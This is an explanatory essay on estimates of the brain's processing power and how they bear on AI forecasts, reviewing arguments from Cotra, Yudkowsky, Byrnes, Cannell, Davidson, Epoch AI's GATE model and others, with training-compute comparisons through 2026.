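The most popular reply to the essay came from Shulman. He wrote that progress in AI depends on compute, research effort and time. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so he thought compute was the biggest source of change and deserved the most attention in a forecast. More compute also helps people find better methods by letting them run more experiments.

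Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher, answered that a steady number of researchers still produces a steady stream of new algorithms. She asked whether the search methods of older game programs could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra compute, or whether chatbots like ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned people's statements into questions, could compete with GPT-3 at any size. Mark Xu, another commenter on the essay, suggested that each algorithm improves with added compute only within a certain range, and gains very little beyond it. Within the old algorithm's range, a new one may cut the compute needed by only a factor of ten or so. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving beyond that range.

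Christiano had commissioned tests on chess programs, and the results fit this picture. With modern algorithms, someone could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. With modern hardware and the old algorithms, they could have won for well under a thousandth of what the winner spent on compute. Hardware had therefore contributed more towards the 1995 standard of play. But reaching the 2015 standard depended mainly on software, because the older programs could hardly reach it on any machine.

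So both sides can find support in chess. Its implications for AI depend on whether existing methods can reach human-level performance with enough compute. If they can, better algorithms will reduce the amount needed. Otherwise, nobody can work out from current methods how much compute is needed. We can't tell which case we are in from an estimate of the brain's processing.

In his reply, Shulman also gave a reason to expect the two lines in Yudkowsky's argument to move together. New algorithms often work badly on old machines, so part of what looks like independent progress in software is programmers adapting to the computers they have. Researchers may then find suitable methods fairly soon after the hardware arrives. Kosoy noted that this would justify treating the brain as an upper bound on the compute needed to run human-level AI, provided that evolution hadn't used an algorithm beyond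 our reach. She didn't see how it justified Cotra's estimates for training a brain-sized network, since a future algorithm might need a very different amount of compute to train a network of the same size.

### Bounds and dates

Karnofsky argued that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the anchors. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he collected passages from Yudkowsky that gave the impression that Cotra's report assumes transformative AI will come from today's machine learning. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but explained why he still found the method useful. He reasoned that if a known method would work with 3e34 FLOP, the most efficient method can't need more than that, and a breakthrough would only make transformative AI arrive sooner.

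Yudkowsky had anticipated this. He said the estimate is an upper bound only if the method would work at all, and he doubted that it would. He expected a GPT-style network the size of a brain to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. His imaginary opponent objected that this was inconsistent with calling Cotra's estimate predictably too high, because if her method might fail, the real requirement might be even higher. Yudkowsky admitted there was "some justice to that" and separated his claim that biological estimates provide very little information about dates from his claim, based on his own view of AI, that Cotra's dates were too late.

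Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute on Astral Codex Ten in 2022. Yudkowsky had subtitled his essay "The Trick That Never Works", and Alexander's title described a trick that "Might Or Might Not Work". Alexander noted that Yudkowsky gave few dates, though he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. In a 2026 retrospective, Alexander thought events had mostly vindicated the assumptions that Cotra's critics attacked, including the assumption that larger networks would keep getting better. But he judged that a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible and put the usual range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

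Yudkowsky was therefore right that Cotra's dates were too late, but the evidence so far counts against his reason for doubting the upper bound. That reason hasn't been tested in isolation, because developers have changed their methods as well as the size of their networks. Two parts of his objection remain valid despite the replies. First, a brain figure can't give a date without a further assumption about how soon people will find a suitable program, which Karnofsky accepts in his defence. Second, because programs improve, a rating is incomplete unless it specifies a program, or at least a year.

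The brain's processing is more informative about the difficulty of human-level AI than its energy use is. If an accurate count puts the brain at 1e15 FLOP/s, then some method of achieving human-level intelligence needs no more than that, and a rating of "hard" can only describe the methods people have found so far.

### One gaming computer

Steven Byrnes kept the brain as an upper bound. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he asked what it would take to run an AI as good at inventing science and technology as the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after the way to build one becomes widely known. In January 2023 he gave a 75 per cent chance that a gaming PC with one RTX 4090, a top Nvidia graphics card, could run such an AI at human speed. He gave an 85 per cent chance that a top gaming PC of 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

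He started from Carlsmith's count of signals and argued that the lower inputs were more realistic. He preferred 1e14 synapses to 1e15 and thought neurons fire closer to 0.1 times a second than once. He allowed between 1e13 and 1e14 signals a second and 1 FLOP for each. In one model he found plausible, a neuron's branches do little more than combine yes-or-no signals with AND and OR, which could take much less than 1 FLOP per signal.

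Byrnes expected human-level AI to need even less processing because programmers don't have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the multiplication, which takes orders of magnitude longer. He thought that writing the brain's learning method directly in code might reduce the processing by a factor of 100, though he said he was giving no justification for the number. This is why he called 1e14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. An RTX 4090 graphics card can do 8.3e13 FLOP/s, slightly less than that bound.

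In December 2025 Byrnes restated the point with an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. Rough emulators ran its games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, but a programmer who tried to write a perfect emulator struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. So copying the console took about 8 or about 1,000 times its clock speed, depending on how exact the copy had to be. The example makes it believable that a thinking program could need far less processing than an exact simulation of the brain, but we don't know how much of a neuron's behaviour the program could leave out.

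### How much the brain remembers

A graphics card is limited by how fast it can read from memory as well as by how fast it can do arithmetic. The RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second. If running a mind means reading 100 trillion synapses many times a second, one card is far too slow. Byrnes argued that the brain holds far less information than the synapse count implies.

1. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which he thought would compress to about 100 gigabytes with little loss.
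2. He guessed that it knows 100 times as much grammar, celebrity gossip, entomology and so on as any person. A person's share of such knowledge would then fit in about 1 gigabyte.
3. About a tenth of the cortex seems to store knowledge of this kind, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes.

As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes. That is only a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes explained that synapses do calculations as well as store information, so a fact that the brain uses in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. A card could read through all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. People probably don't consult everything they know that often, since they sometimes need a friend to jog their memory before they make a connection.

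In June 2024 Byrnes raised the figure to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. He said the change barely affected his conclusion because he had left room for error. But 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit in the card's own 24 gigabytes of memory, and reading that much would take a tenth of a second.

A reader who accepted his count of signals still thought one card was far too little. The RTX 4090 reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrix arithmetic, which means multiplying large tables with few zeros. Each neuron in the brain connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so a table of its connections is nearly all zeros, and most of the card's multiplications would be by zero. The reader estimated that running a brain model this way takes 1e17 FLOP/s, a thousand times the useful arithmetic. A card running only one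 mind would also use each number once before fetching the next. That requires reading about 1e14 bytes a second from memory, which would take 100 cards.

A computer engineer found a larger gap. He estimated that 17 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do the brain's calculations, but that holding its connections in memory would take about 960 data-centre chips. There are 68 trillion connections, which take up 68 terabytes at one byte each. The total cost would be perhaps $50 million, far more than a gaming PC, though he considered it affordable for an AI company.

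The first reader added that the brain's many synapses save computation, so a program that stored the same knowledge more compactly would need more computation. Byrnes doubted this because, by his rough estimate, the brain gets only about a tenth as much thinking out of each FLOP as GPT-3 does. He replied to the engineer that a program needn't copy the brain's wiring. A programmer could give neurons serial numbers and list the active ones, or replace a column of 100 neurons with a single unit. That answers the engineer only if such a program exists and somebody finds it. Byrnes put the same problem first in his own list of doubts. He thought that if he was wrong by three orders of magnitude, the most likely reason was that researchers would miss some principle the brain uses to save computation and make up for it with brute force.

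### How efficient brains are

Jacob Cannell, a critic of both Yudkowsky and Byrnes, argues that engineers can't beat the brain by much. His essay *Brain Efficiency* considers several kinds of efficiency, including speed and how quickly brains learn from data, but its best-developed part is about energy.

Cannell argues that a reliable switch needs about 50 times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. At the minimum, random heat would flip the switch half the time. He then estimates how much power the brain's activity would need with ideal parts. The brain has about a billion metres of wiring, and sending 10 bits a second along all of it would take roughly 1 watt. Its synapses also perform 1e14 to 1e15 small multiplications a second, each accurate to about eight bits, which would take between 0.1 and 1 watt. Real brains use 10 to 20 watts, so on this account they are within about an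 order of magnitude of the limit.

Cannell also argues that the brain is slow because evolution favored memory over speed. On 10 watts, a system can have 1e14 bytes of memory running at the speed of neurons, or run a million times faster with only 1e8 bytes. A learning system needs the larger memory to store a lifetime of experience. Graphics chips have more speed and less memory. A single 2021 chip could do the brain's arithmetic but had less than a thousandth of its memory, so holding one brain-sized network would take about 1,000 chips. Those chips could run about 1,000 copies of the network at once, using roughly a kilowatt per copy.

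Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the physical limit, which would leave computers plenty of room to improve after they match it. If Cannell is right, ordinary hardware progress will be nearly over when computers match the brain, and AI will have to resemble the brain to be economical.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the physics behind Cannell's claim. A reliable bit needs a large store of energy, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. The minimum energy for a digital eight-bit multiplication is about 0.3 electronvolts, while Cannell's method gives 6,000. Moving information has no minimum, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which don't recover energy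 in this way, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. His claim is therefore a judgment about what engineers can build rather than a consequence of the laws of physics.

According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist had earlier expected neurons to be very far from the theoretical limit, because a neuron uses such complicated machinery to send one bit along a fibre.

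Energy may not matter much. Byrnes calculated that a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power would cost $2 an hour in electricity, well below the minimum wage where he lives. The easy, medium and hard classes also depend on the number of operations, not the energy each one uses. The brain could use as little energy per operation as physics allows and still perform a million times more operations than a better program.

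For that reason Cannell's evidence about the brain's software is more relevant to the scale. People recognise what they see within a fraction of a second, so the brain must do it in a few dozen steps, which leaves little room for a shorter method. Artificial networks trained on natural images also develop features like those in the first layer of the visual cortex, which suggests that both found the same good solution. This is decent evidence that the brain's methods for vision are efficient, but it is much weaker evidence for planning or scientific reasoning, which evolution had less time to refine. Cannell himself calls his software argument "softer and less quantitative".

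### A much larger brain figure

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the brain's processing at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. They gave an 80 per cent chance that human-level AI would need processing within four orders of magnitude of that, and thought it unlikely that such AI would be cheap to run by 2043. The figure of less than 1 per cent in their title also reflects obstacles unrelated to the computing needed to run the AI.

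At 1e20 FLOP/s, one human-level system would need about 1.2 million RTX 4090s, roughly nine times as many as Nvidia had reportedly sold when Byrnes wrote. Cannell estimated that the chips Nvidia made in 2021 could do the arithmetic of five million brains. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figure, the same chips could do the arithmetic of only 5 to 50. Their estimate is uncertain by four orders of magnitude either way, which gives a range from 1e16 to 1e25 FLOP/s, or from about 120 cards to 120 billion.

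Cannell's estimate of the energy used per multiplication implies that 1e20 multiplications a second would take 100,000 watts, but the brain uses only 20. If he is even roughly right, the brain can't be performing that many operations. A computer might still need that many to imitate the brain's neurons, but the figure would then be a poor guide to what an AI needs, unless the AI has to imitate neurons.

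### Where the three estimates differ

The table gives each rating twice, once against the writer's own brain figure and once against 1e15 FLOP/s.

| | Byrnes | Cannell | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain figure | 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s | 1e14 to 1e15 operations a second | 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s |
| Processing requirement | At most 1e14, perhaps 100 times less than the brain | About the same as the brain | 80% chance of 1e16 to 1e25 |
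| Class by own brain figure | Medium | Medium | Probably medium |
| Class if the brain is 1e15 | Easy if the hundredfold saving is real, otherwise medium | Medium | Mostly hard |
| Main assumption | Programmers can use the brain's methods without copying its neurons | Evolution left little room for improvement | The brain does vastly more processing than most estimates say, and AI will need a comparable amount |

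All three probably belong in the medium class by their own brain figures, even though one expects a gaming PC to be enough and another expects AI to need millions of them. The scale divides the processing AI needs by the brain's processing, so people who expect AI to need about as much as the brain get similar ratings even if they disagree about the brain figure. Their ratings differ only when we use the same brain figure for all three, and they mainly disagree about what that figure should be.

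That part of the dispute is about neuroscience. If synapses receive 1e13 to 1e14 signals per second, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figure comes to between a million and a hundred million FLOP per signal, while Byrnes allows one. Better models of single neurons could narrow this gap. Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about memory. Cannell credits the brain with 1e15 bits, and Byrnes now credits it with about 1e12. They may differ partly because they are counting different things. Byrnes later suggested that a learning brain keeps track of a huge number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them false, and that a finished program could discard the false ones.

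The arguments about sparse connections and memory speed are about hardware, and engineers can settle them by running sparse networks on real chips. The results could change the price of a human-level system by a factor of 100 or 1,000. They can also affect the rating, depending on what counts as processing. A program that does 1e14 useful operations a second matches Byrnes's highest brain figure. If multiplications by zero also count, the program needs 1e17 operations a second, which is on the boundary of the hard class.

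Measuring brains or chips will not settle the disagreement about undiscovered algorithms, because Byrnes's hundredfold saving, Cannell's belief that the brain's software is already good and Yudkowsky's 1995 home computer are all guesses about programs nobody has written. On Metaculus, 108 people gave a median of 3e17 FLOP/s for an AI on a par with humans, measured five years after the first one appears. Byrnes thinks this is too high by at least three and a half orders of magnitude. He was imagining a new kind of program that can do original science. He suspects the forecasters were imagining something like much larger versions of today's language models, which might pass Metaculus's test because it is less demanding than his standard. If so, both figures could be right, because they describe different algorithms.

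## 2023 to 2025: different requirements for different tasks

Byrnes, Cannell and the Metaculus forecasters each gave human-level AI a single processing requirement. But people do thousands of different mental tasks, and a machine might match them at one with a millionth of the processing it needs for another. Moravec had already estimated different requirements for chess and vision. Between 2023 and 2025, forecasters began to include such differences in their models, which revived an older question about whether intelligence is a single quantity.

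### Why old skills are hard to match

Moravec's paradox is that computers match adults at checkers more easily than they match one-year-olds at seeing and moving. Moravec's explanation was that seeing and moving are much older skills. Animals have been doing both for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Evolution has had far longer to improve the brain's methods for the older skills, which makes those methods harder for engineers to match.

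Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thought a skill's age was only part of the explanation. Animals have also communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do.

Erdil starts from the genome, which is far too small to specify the strength of every synapse. It can describe the brain's layout, learning method and some basic instincts, but each person has to learn the rest. By 2024 AI developers were already using at least as much computation as thirty years of this learning takes, along with far more data. Their systems would have been superhuman if they had learned as efficiently as brains. The brain must therefore have better algorithms, at least for some tasks.

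He expects those to be tasks that are old and made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions. General reasoning is too recent, and communication did not make a large enough difference, because an animal that communicates well gains little when the others around it communicate badly.

This also suggests why the paradox seems so strange. Nearly everyone is good at the skills that evolution has heavily optimized, so we think of them as easy. People's metabolisms don't differ tenfold in efficiency, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. Erdil proposes using this variation as a rough forecasting rule. He expects AI to take over a task sooner when the best people are further ahead of the typical person after the same amount of training.

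The early entries on his list include the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, software engineering, and arts such as writing novels and composing music. He also puts much of senior management there, though he expects people to keep those jobs for social and legal reasons. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come late because their work needs dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but he expects AI to be able to do their jobs sooner because they don't rely heavily on perception and movement.

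Erdil calls the picture speculative. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raises the more basic objection that Moravec's paradox describes what AI researchers chose to work on and can't predict what will be easy. Hanson had made a similar complaint about Moravec's examples. Erdil's list at least contains predictions made in advance, so people can check them.

However, the list is an imperfect guide to how much processing each task needs. Software engineering is near the front partly because programmers have put so much code online for networks to learn from. Another task might come late because examples are scarce, even if a trained system would need very little processing to do it.

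### From 20 to 100 per cent of tasks

Cotra's model had one threshold, the compute needed to train transformative AI. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), used two. The first was the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. The second was the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform all of them. Davidson called the difference between the two the effective FLOP gap. "Readily" means organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

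The choice of 20 per cent is fairly arbitrary. At 5 per cent, one success such as self-driving cars could be enough to reach the starting point, and at 50 per cent AI might already be transforming the economy.

Davidson combined several kinds of weak evidence. His best guess was a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from about one to eight was plausible. In his central case, 1e32 FLOP with 2020 methods is enough for 20 per cent of tasks and 1e36 is enough for all of them.

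| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and two more jumps of that size might cross the gap | About 5 |
| Brain size | A brain ten times as large might be enough to cross it | About 2 |
| Time to get feedback | Some tasks may need training with ten-second horizons and others with horizons of a month | More than 5 |
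| Limits of AI in 2023 | Even 300 times the compute of the largest existing run wouldn't reach 20 per cent | Less than 9 |
| Partly automated jobs | The tasks in a job depend on one another, so AI that can take over some of them may be close to doing them all | Smaller |

The brain-size estimate uses the finding that a brain 10 per cent larger is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. Repeating that increase until the brain is ten times as large gives about 120 extra points. Davidson described this extrapolation as heroic, but thought 120 points would be more than enough. A network ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute, so the estimate is two orders of magnitude.

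It also assumes that intelligence varies along a single line, as Davidson himself pointed out in a post about the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. An AI may be far ahead of people at tasks that reward memorising huge amounts of information or never losing concentration, and far behind at others. It could then automate a fifth of the economy's cognitive work while remaining far from automating the rest. He compares this with farming, where most people worked in 1700. Machines may since have taken over more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks people did then, but the methods used didn't bring anyone close to automating the rest.

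The size of the gap affects how much warning people get. Davidson estimated that investment alone would increase the effective compute of the largest training run by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years. His full model also accounts for AI speeding up research on chips and software, which reduces the time to five years. When he varied all the inputs together, the median was about three years.

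The time AI takes to go from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks also depends on how much compute full automation needs. Davidson gave about a 25 per cent chance that it would take less than a year if the median requirement was 1e36 FLOP, and about 40 per cent if the median was 1e31. If the total requirement is low, the gap between the compute needed for 20 per cent and for 100 per cent can't be very large, and developers can cross much of it by devoting more of the world's existing chips to one training run.

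### Nine orders of magnitude of running compute

Davidson's gap concerns training, so it doesn't give tasks a place on the easy, medium and hard scale. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, supply the missing part. GATE is Epoch AI's model of how investment in AI could change the economy. It arranges all the tasks that workers do along a line, with the easiest to automate at 0 and the hardest at 1. For a task at position i, replacing one worker takes at least this much running compute:

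10^(15 + 9i) FLOP per year

Moving a tenth of the way along the line multiplies the requirement by about eight, and moving the whole way multiplies it by a billion.

The easy end of the range is based on character recognition, one of the first tasks that computers took over. An early neural network used up to about a million FLOP to recognise a character, which at 20 characters a second comes to 6e14 FLOP a year, rounded up to 1e15 in the model. The hard end is based on Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, or about 3e22 FLOP a year. The model uses 1e24 to allow for the brain's efficiency.

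The number 1e15 therefore appears at both ends, as a yearly total at the easy end and a rate per second at the hard end. In FLOP/s, the easiest task needs about 3e7 and the hardest about 3e16. With a brain figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, the boundary of the easy class falls almost exactly halfway along the line, so half of all tasks are easy, half are medium and none are hard. If the spread were eleven orders of magnitude, the most that *GATE* allows, about 5 per cent of tasks would be hard.

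These requirements are in effective compute, with 2025 as the reference year. If better software made each FLOP 100 times as effective, every task would need a hundredth of the physical processing, and the share of easy tasks would rise from 50 to 72 per cent.

A separate formula gives the share of tasks that AI can do after a training run of a given size. The share stays at 10 per cent until training compute reaches a threshold, then rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute until it reaches 100 per cent.

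1. Full automation takes 10^36.5 effective FLOP, a value based on Cotra's report. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5e25, or 10^25.7, so the distance to cover is 10.8 orders of magnitude.
2. The share rises only over the last 55 per cent of that distance, or 5.9 orders of magnitude. The threshold is therefore 10^30.6, or about 4e30 FLOP.
3. A run of 1e33 FLOP is 2.4 orders of magnitude above the threshold. The share is 10 + 90 × 2.4 / 5.9, or about 47 per cent.

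The table repeats this for other training runs and adds the running compute for the hardest task that each one makes possible.

| Effective training compute | Share of tasks automated | Running compute for the hardest of them | Class if the brain is 1e15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4e30 FLOP or less | 10% | 3e8 FLOP/s | Easy |
| 1e32 FLOP | 32% | 2e10 FLOP/s | Easy |
| 1e33 FLOP | 47% | 5e11 FLOP/s | Easy |
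| 1e34 FLOP | 62% | 1e13 FLOP/s | Medium |
| 1e35 FLOP | 77% | 3e14 FLOP/s | Medium |
| 3e36 FLOP | 100% | 3e16 FLOP/s | Medium |

By these numbers, an AI that can do almost half of the economy's tasks needs less than a thousandth of the brain's processing to run, but training it takes a billion times as much computation as a brain does in a human lifetime. The training figures are based on Cotra's anchors and share their uncertainty. *GATE* lets users set the requirement for full automation anywhere from 1e33 to 1e41.

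Developers can partly make up for a training run that is too small by running the finished system with more compute on each problem. In the default settings, each order of magnitude missing from training requires two extra orders of magnitude of running compute, and developers can make up at most 2.5 orders of magnitude this way. For example, the task at the midpoint of the line needs 1e12 FLOP/s after a large enough training run but 1e14 after a run ten times too small, which changes its rating from easy to medium.

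Nobody has measured where real tasks fall on the line. The model has one example for each end and assumes an even spread between them, mainly because this makes the mathematics manageable. It doesn't distinguish manual work from mental work. Although it gives tasks different requirements, it still treats ability as a single quantity, because it puts the tasks in one fixed order and a system that can do the hardest task can do all the others.

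### Whether ability is a single quantity

Stuart Armstrong, who studied the risks of advanced AI, had questioned this in a 2014 essay, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor called *g*. Armstrong noted that *g* only describes how human abilities are correlated. It doesn't show that people are good at every possible task, or that a machine's abilities must be correlated in the same way.

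Armstrong imagined minds with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each rated from 0 to 100. A mind's power is the product of its ratings, so a balanced mind rated (10, 10, 10) has a power of 1,000 and a lopsided one rated (100, 5, 5) has a power of 2,500. If both take the same effort to build, the lopsided one is the better choice. Combining specialists may not increase their power. In Armstrong's example, joining (100, 5, 5) to (5, 100, 5) produces (21, 21, 5), which has a power of 2,205, less than the 2,500 of each specialist alone.

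If effort is measured by processing, the same number of FLOP/s could run several very different minds. Whether any of them counts as human-level depends on which abilities one requires.

One reader answered that people learn chemical engineering and programming, which evolution never prepared them for, so a general mind that then specialises must be effective. Armstrong thought this might only show that a little understanding and planning can achieve a lot. Another reader suggested that the closest thing to general intelligence is an ability to acquire new skills. Armstrong still believed that general intelligence was possible. Much of the evidence for his argument was that AI had succeeded only in narrow areas such as chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and this evidence is much weaker now that one language model can do many kinds of work.

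The view that the human mind has many parts has lasted better. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes human cognition as a collection of distinct abilities shaped by evolution. It requires an AGI to have at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, so a system that excelled at a few things but did very poorly at others would not qualify.

In American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019), Peter Denning and Ted Lewis went further and ranked machines by what they can learn, leaving out processing power. A thermostat is at the bottom because it can't learn. Above it are programs that follow rules written by people, then networks that learn from labelled examples, and then systems that improve without a trainer. This last group includes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned grandmaster-level chess in nine hours by playing against itself. Higher still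 are collections of interacting agents. The top two levels, for machines that are creative on their own and machines that think and understand, had no working examples.

Machines at one level can't learn some of the things that machines at the next level can, and making them faster doesn't change this. A thermostat with 1e20 FLOP/s could still only control temperature. The same caution applies to the three classes, because a processing requirement is only meaningful for a program that can do the task at all. But speed can matter a great deal within a level, and Denning and Lewis themselves credit Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov mainly to speed.

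They concluded that human intelligence may not be computable, partly because the top levels were empty and partly because so much human thinking depends on social life. Neither reason is strong. Researchers had not built such machines by 2019, but that doesn't show that nobody can, and a machine that uses language can take part in social life to some degree.

### Abilities that improve together

Recent test results give a better answer to Armstrong. Developers now train one large network on a broad mixture of material, and models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at programming and reasoning too. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, rank AI models. The median correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.79 for tests in the same field and 0.68 for tests in different fields, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A model's rank on a mathematics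 test therefore predicts its rank on a programming test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best explains the differences between models. That sum explained about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. A single factor typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's test scores, so by this measure AI models look about as general as humans.

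The correlations probably overstate how closely abilities on different tasks are linked. As Epoch AI noted, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so scores on different tests tend to correlate when the results span a long period. This hides real differences between current models. Researchers have also disagreed about the number of factors underlying performance. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 analysis found a single general factor in language models, while another found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

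Even a perfect general factor would leave the size of each step unclear. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch's capability index with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. Such an index can rank systems, but the distances between them depend on its designer's assumptions.

More importantly, two abilities can improve together and still need very different amounts of training compute to reach human level. Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute makes a family of models better at both writing essays and repairing engines. The two abilities would be perfectly correlated, but the models might match people at essays after 1e26 FLOP of training and at engines only after 1e36. The benchmark results are good evidence that one method can improve many abilities, which makes Armstrong's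 world of incompatible specialists less likely, but they don't show that those abilities have similar processing requirements.

### One label for many tasks

If human-level AI has to do every cognitive task that people do, its rating depends almost entirely on the most demanding one, because a machine that can run the program for that task can also run the others. Running them all at once adds little. For example, three programs that need 1e10, 1e12 and 1e15 FLOP/s need about 1.001e15 FLOP/s together.

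The rating can therefore depend on which tasks people include. Davidson counts anything the brain does as cognitive, including a plumber making sense of what is under the sink. If Erdil is right about old skills, work like this will be among the last that AI can match. Someone who counts only jobs done at a computer would exclude the plumber's work, and could give the same technology a lower difficulty rating.

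A forecaster can also rate each task separately and report how many fall into each class. Separate ratings are more useful for predicting economic effects, because businesses can start using AI for the easy tasks without waiting for the hardest one. With *GATE*'s default settings and an estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, human-level AI as a whole is rated medium, but half the tasks are rated easy.

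## 2025 and 2026: the scale against what AI systems now do

One H100 chip does about 1e15 arithmetic operations a second, which matches the central estimate for the brain, and AI companies now run hundreds of thousands of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, or 7e20 FLOP/s. That is enough arithmetic for 700,000 human-level AI systems if each needs 1e15 FLOP/s, or for 700 if human-level AI is hard and each needs 1e18. The site could run at least one copy at full speed unless the requirement were nearly six orders of magnitude above the brain estimate.

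Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but OpenAI did for GPT-3. Each of its 175 billion parameters is used in one multiplication and one addition for every word fragment, so a fragment takes about 3.5e11 FLOP. People speak about 2.5 words a second, or a little over three fragments, so GPT-3 needs about 1e12 FLOP/s to generate text at the speed of human speech, which puts it right on the boundary between easy and medium.

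GPT-3 was far from human-level, and more recent models usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If a model of GPT-3's size wrote 100 fragments of reasoning for each fragment of its answer, it would need about 1e14 FLOP/s to keep up with a human speaker, which is well inside the medium class. Two systems with identical networks can therefore get different ratings if one writes more reasoning before it answers.

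Counting FLOP/s also misses some of the improvement in AI chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity of AI chips to run agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold. Epoch's index for running agents also includes memory and communication between chips. Byrnes's critics thought limits on these two would stop a gaming PC from running a mind.

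### Training runs against Cotra's anchors

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of September 2026 was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. Epoch estimates that it took about 5e26 FLOP, 500 times Cotra's figure of 1e24 FLOP for a human lifetime. Erdil gives a range of 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP for the first thirty years of life, which would make Grok 4's training 50 to 5,000 times as large.

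Grok 4 still couldn't match an adult at everything. Cotra had allowed for such a shortfall by putting the median for her lifetime anchor at 1e28 FLOP instead of 1e24.

Her anchors are based on the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison has to account for five years of improvement in methods by the time of Grok 4. The table shows how many orders of magnitude Grok 4's training compute fell below each median, first in physical compute and then in effective compute under two estimates of how fast methods improved.

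| Anchor | Median | Shortfall in physical compute | Shortfall if methods improved 3x a year | Shortfall if methods improved 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 FLOP | 1.3 | Passed | Passed |
| Short horizon | 1e31 FLOP | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Genome | 3e33 FLOP | 6.8 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 FLOP | 7.8 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 FLOP | 11.3 | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Evolution | 1e41 FLOP | 14.3 | 11.9 | 10.4 |

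On either estimate, developers had passed the lifetime median by 2025 and were approaching the short-horizon median. Grok 4 wasn't transformative, but this hardly counts against Cotra's forecast, because she gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of her weight. A capable system trained with 1e31 effective FLOP would be much more informative, because it would suggest that the anchors above that amount are too high.

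Physical compute alone won't reach 1e31 FLOP soon. At full capacity, the New Carlisle site could do 1e28 FLOP in about five and a half months, but 1e31 would take it 450 years. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Jaeho Lee (2025) expected one Microsoft site to be able to do more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, so that is about 4.5e27 FLOP a month, enough to reach 1e28 in a little over two months.

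Epoch also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, someone should have trained a model with about 2.5e27 FLOP by mid-2026. Perhaps someone did and kept the figure private, or companies may have used the chips to run experiments and serve paying customers.

### Which of Cotra's inputs were wrong

Cotra's inputs implied that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 4e26 FLOP, close to Grok 4's 5e26. Astral Codex Ten credits her with roughly predicting both the growth in spending and the fall in hardware prices. She left out the growth from longer training runs, but her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch's data shows a gain of about 3 times.

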